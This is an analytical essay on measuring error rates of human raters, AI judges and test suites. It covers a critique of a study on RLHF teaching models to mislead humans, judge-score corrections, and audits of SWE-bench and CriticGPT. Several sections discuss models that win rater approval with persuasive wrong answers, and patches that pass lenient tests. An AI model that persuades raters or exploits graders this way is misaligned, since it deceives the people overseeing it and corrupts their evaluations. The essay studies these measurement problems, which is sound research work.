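Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind this experiment and found serious problems with the training. The code cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question, according to a check with GPT-4o. The reward models never saw the passages. Under these conditions, training can't teach a model to answer correctly and can only reward arguments that sound right. When they reproduced the experiment, each trained model gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of questions.

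Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model, step-by-step reasoning and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they went back to the shortened passages and kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The shortened passages therefore explain most of the missing improvement, but not the whole difference between the two experiments.

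The original researchers replied in a version of the critique published on the LessWrong forum, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitated people who have no time to check a long document. The second argument is not very convincing, because the raters in their own study could read the passage. Their paper presented the training as standard practice and mentioned neither limitation.

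The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces this effect, but the measured error rates still describe how raters judged those particular models. The programming result also looks more secure, although the program cut off around a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues say in the forum version that they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect.

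However, Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human raters. They regard the problem as absent when reward and accuracy rise together, but both also rise in the running example, where accuracy goes from 50% to 70% while the false-positive rate goes from 30% to 50%. In their corrected training, the share of wrong answers fell from 51% to 28%, so raters' false-positive rate could have risen by as much as 80% in relative terms without increasing the share of answers that were both wrong and approved. It seems plausible that a model learns less persuasion when it has an easier way to earn reward, but only a new study with human raters could confirm this.

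A newer study, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), also found that approval and misleading language rose together. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the highest satisfaction rating, a 48% increase, while four kinds of misleading language became more common on a shopping-advice test. On a test of political neutrality, vague "weasel words" rose by 9.8% and unverified claims by 4.2%. These figures do not give a false-positive rate, which would require knowing how often misleading responses received the highest rating before and after training.

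### Error rates borrowed from another model

Developers increasingly use AI judges in place of human raters, and several recent papers correct the judges' scores for their known mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For a judge that approves or rejects outputs, it is

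accuracy = (approval rate − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR).

In the running example, before training, this gives (55 − 30) / 50, or 50%, which is correct. The error rates come from a calibration set, a smaller group of outputs that people have also graded. Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works if the calibration set is easier or harder than the test set, as long as the judge's error rates are the same on both. Some other corrections fail in that situation.

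A judge's error rates measured on one model apply to a later model only if the later model is no better or worse at convincing the judge, which is what a study of exploitation is meant to test. If a developer applies the original rates of 30% and 20% to the trained model's approval rate of 71%, the formula gives (71 − 30) / 50, or 82%. The true accuracy is 70%, so the developer reports a gain of 32 points instead of 20.

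Re-grading the approvals would expose this mistake. If accuracy were 82% and the false-positive rate were 30%, only 5.4% of all outputs would be both approved and wrong, but experts find 15%, so at least one of the borrowed error rates must be wrong.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the size of this error in general. If the developer takes the error rates from model B and applies them to model A, whose accuracy is p, the estimate for A is too high by

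Let B be the model before training on human feedback and A the model after it. If an evaluator corrects A's approval rate using rater error rates measured on B, the estimate of A's accuracy minus its true accuracy, p, equals [(1 − p) × (FPR of A − FPR of B) − p × (FNR of A − FNR of B)] / (1 − FPR of B − FNR of B). Here FPR is the share of a model's incorrect outputs that raters approve, and FNR is the share of its correct outputs that they reject.

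Here "FPR of A" means the judge's false-positive rate on A's outputs. The example gives 0.3 × 0.2 / 0.5, or 12 percentage points. The denominator is close to zero for a weak judge, so even small differences between the models can produce large errors.

Fiedler tested the problem on biology questions with two small language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer.

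| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% |
| Share the judge approved | 69.9% | 82.6% |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 65.2% | 60.5% |
| Judge's false-negative rate | 25.4% | 1.2% |
| Accuracy corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% |

Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 points, but the judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the error rates measured on Qwen put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3. When the same error rates are used for both models, the formula divides the difference between their approval rates by a single number, which is less than 1 for an imperfect judge that does better than chance. The correction therefore preserved the reversal already present in the raw scores and enlarged the gap.

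The ranking was wrong mainly because of false negatives. The judge rejected a quarter of Gemma's correct answers and almost none of Qwen's. Its false-positive rates for the two models were fairly similar, so an auditor who compared only those rates would have missed the main problem.

Measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model removed the confident mistake, but the resulting interval, from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead, was so wide that the comparison was almost useless. Another method, PPI++, starts from each model's accuracy on a sample of outputs graded by people and adjusts it using the judge's scores, much like the doubly robust estimator described earlier. It correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the lead, at about 14 points.

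Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model before deciding whether to use the same rates for both. Sharing rates can distort the comparison even when they are similar. On mathematics questions, the difference in the judge's overall quality between the two models could have been due to chance, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were practically equal.

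Error rates borrowed from other models have also worked well. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback, but also over 75% of the invalid feedback. People had graded the feedback from six of the models. Jain and colleagues estimated the judges' error rates from five of these and used those rates to predict the sixth model's accuracy. The largest error was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 15.8 points without any human grades.

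The judges' error rates were probably similar across those six models, or differences between judges cancelled out. Jain and colleagues call stable error rates a strong assumption. Their test compared models from different developers, and a model trained to win one judge's approval would be a much harder case.

### Choices between two answers

When raters choose between two answers instead of approving or rejecting one, re-grading only the winning answers leaves the losing answers unchecked, just as re-grading only approvals leaves the rejected ones unchecked. If the winner is wrong, the rater may have passed over a correct answer, or both answers may have been wrong. A rater can make a mistake about correctness only when exactly one of the two answers is correct, so experts have to grade both.

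Suppose a model is right half the time and raters compare 1,000 pairs of its answers, with the two answers in each pair right or wrong independently. About 250 pairs contain two right answers, 250 contain two wrong ones and 500 contain one of each. If raters choose the wrong answer in 30% of the mixed pairs, 250 + 150 = 400 of the winning answers are wrong, or 40%. After training, the model is right 70% of the time, and raters choose the wrong answer in 40% of the mixed pairs.

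| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers correct | 250 | 490 |
| Both answers wrong | 250 | 90 |
| One correct, one wrong | 500 | 420 |
| Wrong answer chosen in a mixed pair | 150 | 168 |
| Wrong share among winners | 40.0% | 25.8% |
| Raters' error rate on mixed pairs | 30% | 40% |

The winning answers look much better after training, even though raters make more mistakes on mixed pairs, where only one answer is correct. If experts graded the losing answers only where the winner was wrong, they would find the 150 mistakes raters made before training, but not the 350 mixed pairs in which raters chose correctly. Experts therefore also need to grade losing answers from pairs with a correct winner, and a random sample is enough.

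Developers can also ask raters to choose between an answer from the trained model and one from the original model. Once experts have graded both answers, the choices fall into four groups.

| Trained model's answer | Original model's answer | What a preference for the trained model means |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | The rater chose correctly |
| Wrong | Correct | The rater made a mistake in the trained model's favour |
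| Wrong | Wrong | The trained model's error was more convincing |
| Correct | Correct | The rater preferred it for some other reason |

If raters generally preferred the trained model's style, they would make more mistakes in its favour and fewer in the original model's favour. If they had become worse at recognising correct answers, they would make more mistakes of both kinds. The pairs with two wrong answers test persuasion most directly. If the two models' errors were equally convincing and the order of the answers was random, raters would choose each model about half the time. If they chose the trained model in 130 of 200 such pairs, or 65%, the 95% interval would be about 58% to 72%.

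Corrected win rates do not show whether a model's answers are correct. Lee and colleagues also applied their formula to Chatbot Arena, where an AI judge predicted which of two responses people would prefer. The formula removed most of the judge's bias for all six models tested, but they treated the human votes as the truth. If people voted for persuasive wrong answers, the corrected win rate would still count those votes as wins.

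## Published audits that re-graded only passes or only failures

Several published audits of AI outputs re-graded only the outputs that had first passed or only those that had first failed. In most of these audits, an automated test suite gave the first verdict, so the results are about test errors rather than human errors. The arithmetic is the same, with "passed the tests" in place of "approved".

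Three of the audits concern SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The patch passes if it satisfies hidden tests for the repair and does not break the rest of the project.

### Maintainers' verdicts on code that passed

METR asked four maintainers of three of these projects to review patches that five models had written for 95 of the problems. The maintainers reviewed 265 patches that had passed the tests and 31 that had failed, and decided whether they would merge each one. In its main analysis, METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would have rejected.

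On average, the share of patches that passed the tests was 34.9 percentage points higher than the share that maintainers merged. Under METR's counting method, this gap is the approved-and-wrong share, because it consists of patches that maintainers rejected after they passed the tests.

The more widely quoted gap is 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. METR had also given the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, without identifying them as the originals. The maintainers merged 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so that a model whose patches were merged as often as the human ones would score 100%.

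Together, the two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests and maintainers merged about 23%. Maintainers therefore rejected about 61% of the passing patches, or about 42% after the adjustment, which METR describes as roughly half.

Dividing by 0.68 amounts to the Rogan–Gladen correction described earlier, with the maintainers as the imperfect test. It assumes they reject 32% of the patches that deserve merging and never merge one that does not. If they also merged 10% of the undeserving patches, the adjusted share would be 49% instead of 42%. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from 47 patches, with a 95% interval of about 54% to 80%. That alone could put the adjusted gap between 15 and 29 points, and METR's published intervals omit this uncertainty.

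METR also told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests, to make up for the automatic checks they would normally have. This may have made them more lenient. But they rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring a project's conventions, which the tests were not meant to detect. "Wrong" here means "not fit to merge", so the share of passing patches that failed to repair the fault is smaller than the share counted as wrong.

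The study supports an estimate of the share of passing patches that are wrong. In an appendix, METR calls the share of passing patches that maintainers merge the "false positive rate", but this is the positive predictive value. The tests' false-positive rate is the share of unmergeable patches that pass, so it also depends on how many failing patches are unmergeable. If maintainers would have merged none of the failing patches, the rate is about 45%, or 36% after the adjustment for human-written patches.

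### Newer models and the same tests

The study also allows a rough comparison over time, since its models date from mid-2024 to late 2025. The tests passed 30 patches by the oldest model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 63 by the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR reports that maintainers merged roughly a third to a half as many patches as the tests passed. If that ratio holds for both models, and if none of the failing patches deserved merging, the tests' false-positive rate rose from about 19–24% to about 50–57%.

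METR's breakdown of the rejections suggests that this rise occurred because the obvious errors disappeared first, as in the example in the previous section. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the share of mergeable patches hardly grew, but many patches that would have failed the tests now passed, and their only problem was poor code quality. Unmergeable patches were more likely to pass because they were closer to being right. With human raters, a rise like this could look like exploitation.

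METR is cautious about the trend. The raw gap widened by 15.5 points a year, but when METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the adjusted gap widened by 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1.

### One valid patch among 27 issues

One of METR's two reasons for treating all failing patches as unmergeable is based on the 31 failing patches that maintainers did review. These patches covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of those issues (3.7%).

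If the 27 issues were a random sample of those with failing patches, the 95% interval would be 0.1% to 19%. The table applies several values to the averages above. The error rates treat the maintainers' decisions as correct, and the last column includes the adjustment for human-written patches.

| Failing patches that maintainers would merge | Tests' false-positive rate | Tests' false-negative rate | Adjusted gap |
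|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (METR's main assumption) | 45% | 0% | 24 points |
| 3.7% (the side check) | 46% | 6% | 22 points |
| 19% (upper limit) | 50% | 26% | 12 points |
| 39% (same as for passing patches) | 58% | 42% | about 0 |

METR's main finding still holds. Even at the upper limit, half of the adjusted gap remains, and it vanishes only if maintainers would merge failing patches as often as passing ones, which would make the tests useless. The false-negative rate, the share of valid patches that fail, is much less certain. It would be about 6% and could plausibly be 26%. METR uses the term for its 3.7% figure, which is actually the share of failing patches that were valid.

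The interval also assumes random selection, but METR acknowledges in a footnote that the 31 patches, which came from a pilot and a secondary check, were not deliberately chosen at random. If they were unusually bad or good, the true share could lie outside the interval. If we assume nothing about how they were chosen, the limits on the true share are nearly as wide as if nobody had reviewed any failing patches. Reviewing a random 90 of the roughly 195 failing patches would have given a much better estimate, for about a third of the work the maintainers had already done on the passing ones.

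METR's other reason is that humans had already screened the problems in SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers examined 1,699 problems from the original benchmark, with three labelling each one. OpenAI removed every problem that any of the three considered seriously flawed. The developers flagged 61.1% of the problems for tests that might reject valid solutions, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in total.

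This should have greatly reduced the number of valid patches that fail. But the screening was itself one-sided, because the developers had to rate how likely each problem's tests were to reject valid solutions but could report overly lenient tests only in a free-text field for other issues. Such screening could easily leave many lenient tests in the benchmark, and the maintainers' rejections are consistent with that.

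### Problems that a model often failed

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published two weeks before METR's study, started from the failures. It covers 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. The first grades again came from automated tests. At least six experienced engineers then reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault an engineer reported.

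OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems, or 82 of the 138.

| Fault | Problems | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require details of the code that the description does not mention | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description does not mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% |

One problem requires a tool that reads type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of data the code expects. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", but that name isn't in the description. A correct solution that gives the function another name fails before any tests run.

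The 82 problems are 16.4% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI's summary attributes all of them to tests that reject correct solutions, but its own categories clearly support this only for the first two rows, which make up 15% of the benchmark. Both figures are minimums. Nobody audited the other 362 problems, and the second team checked only the faults that engineers reported, not the problems they had passed as sound, so its review could only lower the count.

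Those 362 problems probably have fewer overly strict tests, since o3 passed their tests consistently, but they may still have some. OpenAI found signs that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training, and a model that remembers the original patch can pass a test that it couldn't pass from the problem description alone. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

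This audit cannot show how often wrong solutions pass. If a problem had lenient tests, o3 would usually have passed it, so it would rarely have been among the 138. Selecting problems by failure therefore tends to leave out the tests that would let a model exploit its grader.

Auditing only failures suited OpenAI's purpose because it wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. Scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 faulty ones would score 83.6%, so there was little room for legitimate improvement.

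In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) had earlier used the same approach on a smaller scale. They identified 85 problems that none of the five leading systems had solved, examined 40 of them, and judged 14 invalid. Extending that share to all 85 gave an error rate of about 6% for the benchmark, and including problems that only one or two systems had solved raised the estimate to 10%. They concluded that the true rate was between 5% and 10%, well below OpenAI's minimum of 16%.

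The two audits used different problems and reviewers, so part of the disagreement may come from differences in their standards. But Brand and Denain's method also counts a problem as sound if most systems solved it, much as METR counts failing patches as unmergeable. Epoch AI, which published Brand and Denain's report, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still quotes the 5–10% estimate.

### Why 1 in 27 and 59.4% can both be right

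METR's 3.7% and OpenAI's 59.4% measure different things. METR counted issues on which a particular failing patch was valid, while OpenAI counted problems whose tests could reject a valid solution. The two figures are compatible because a patch can fail a faulty test and also be wrong for another reason.

If 59.4% of all failing patches were written for problems with faulty tests, and a tenth of those patches were valid, then 5.9% of all failing patches would be valid, which is close to METR's figure. For the share to exceed the upper limit of 19%, about a third of the failing patches on faulty problems would have to be valid. That is possible, since in one of OpenAI's examples, models often made the repair that the description asked for but failed tests for two other repairs that it did not mention.

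The audits also selected problems differently. OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, where faulty tests should be common. METR's 27 issues came from three projects, and each needed only one failing patch to be included, perhaps from a weak model on a sound problem.

OpenAI checked whether a solution works, while METR checked whether a maintainer would merge it. If the tests reject a patch that works but is badly written, the rejection is false by OpenAI's standard and correct by METR's. Since maintainers turned down most of the patches that passed the tests, they would presumably also have turned down many that worked but failed the tests.

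Neither figure is the tests' false-negative rate, because neither audit counted the valid patches that failed in a representative set.

### How OpenAI chose which SWE-bench Pro tasks to review

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer coding tasks, 731 of them public. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

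In the audit, an automated filter first read the task instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks as probably faulty. OpenAI then ran two separate reviews of those 286 tasks in parallel. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task, which gave 249.

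OpenAI divided both numbers by all 731 tasks, for shares of 27.4% and 34.1%. This treats the 445 unflagged tasks as sound, although neither review covered them. The shares are therefore minimums, as long as the reviewers did not report faults that weren't there. The reviews directly measured how often the filter was right when it flagged a task, which was 70% of the time according to the agents and the researcher, and 87% according to the engineers. They did not measure how many broken tasks the filter missed, which could be many or almost none.

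The reviewers also knew that the tasks were suspicious. The engineers had to form their own judgement before using the filter's analysis, but people who expect faults may still be more likely to see them. OpenAI could have tested this by mixing in some unflagged tasks, which would also have let it estimate how many broken tasks the filter missed.

The choice of tasks may have affected which faults OpenAI found. The filter used records of failed attempts, which tend to reveal tests that are too strict. When a test is too lenient, an incomplete solution passes and leaves no failure to examine. The agents and the researcher found lenient tests to be the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, while the engineers found this in 9.4%.

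A random sample gave a different result. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks and identifies lenient tests as the most common grading fault. In one task, users were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. The audit was informal, relied heavily on the AI model Claude, and gives no count comparable to OpenAI's 4.1% or 9.4%. But it sampled tasks regardless of whether models had failed them, so it had a fair chance of finding lenient tests.

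Another audit re-graded both passes and failures. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports that Datacurve randomly selected 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had an AI judge assess whether each patch solved the problem. According to the article, the benchmark's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time.

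Read literally, these figures are the false-positive and false-negative rates that one-sided audits cannot provide. But they could also be shares of all 900 patches. In that case, if half of the patches were wrong and 8.5% of all patches were wrongly approved, the false-positive rate would be 17%. The AI judge's mistakes would also affect the figures, particularly if it tended to accept the same faulty patches as the tests.

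These results do not necessarily conflict with the LessWrong audit. A lenient test causes a false pass only when a model submits an incomplete solution. Lenient tests can therefore be the more common fault among tasks even if false rejections are more common among patches.

### Training answers that people had called flawless

In an older study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, OpenAI researchers McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to point out errors in ChatGPT's answers. They then ran it on a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a first human rater had called "flawless". Most of the tasks in that data did not involve code.

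A contractor reviewed an answer only if the first rater had called it flawless and CriticGPT had flagged a problem with it. The contractor could see CriticGPT's comments during the review. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the comments identified a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially.

This shows that raters had approved faulty answers, some of which had entered the training data. The 24% applies only to the "flawless" answers in which CriticGPT reported problems, not to all of them. If there were 1,000 "flawless" answers and CriticGPT reported problems in 300, the contractors would have confirmed faults in 72, or 7.2% of the 1,000. The other 700 could contain any number of further faults.

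The 24% also depends on which reported problems the researchers sent for review. McAleese and colleagues found that prioritizing comments that their reward model scored highly made reviews more likely to uncover a real problem. A team that reviewed only those comments would therefore have reported a higher percentage for the same raters.

Even a complete review of the "flawless" answers would give only the share of approved answers that were faulty, not the raters' false-positive rate, which is the share of faulty answers they approved. Suppose the 72 were the only faulty answers that raters had approved. The false-positive rate would be 10% if they had marked down 648 other faulty answers, and 50% if they had marked down only 72 others.

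McAleese and colleagues compare the 24% with a replication in which a second contractor, who saw no comments, gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. It is unclear from the description whether this replication used only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. If it did, the 18-point difference comes from the comments. If it used "flawless" answers in general, part of the difference comes from the selection, and the 6% is the better guide to how many of those answers were faulty.

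In both cases the second judgement is a weak reference standard. The second contractor in the replication was presumably no more careful than the first and may have missed the same errors. Contractors who saw CriticGPT's comments had help, but CriticGPT sometimes reported problems that did not exist, and McAleese and colleagues warn that these could mislead people. Some of the 24% may therefore be good answers that contractors marked down because of such comments.

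The paper also used a test set selected in the opposite way, made up of programming answers that a rater had scored low while pointing out a clear fault. A person had already caught every error in this set, so it leaves out the errors that raters missed. McAleese and colleagues found its faults easier to detect and usually less severe than those in their other main test set.

For the other set, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle faults into ChatGPT's code. Because the researchers knew where the faults were, they could measure how often another person found them, and contractors caught substantially fewer than CriticGPT did. This comes closer to a false-positive rate, because the researchers chose code they knew was wrong, regardless of whether a rater had approved it. However, the contractors had checked that CriticGPT or an earlier critic sometimes missed the inserted faults,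 so these faults were harder to find than a model's natural errors.

An experiment in the appendix used no inserted faults. The researchers collected pairs of ChatGPT's programs for hard competition problems, one that passed the problem's tests and one that failed, and gave contractors up to 20 minutes to pick the one that passed. These are the mixed pairs described in the previous section, so the share of wrong choices measures how often the contractors erred, without selection by an earlier verdict. The contractors did worse on harder problems, and comments from an early critic model did not help them significantly.
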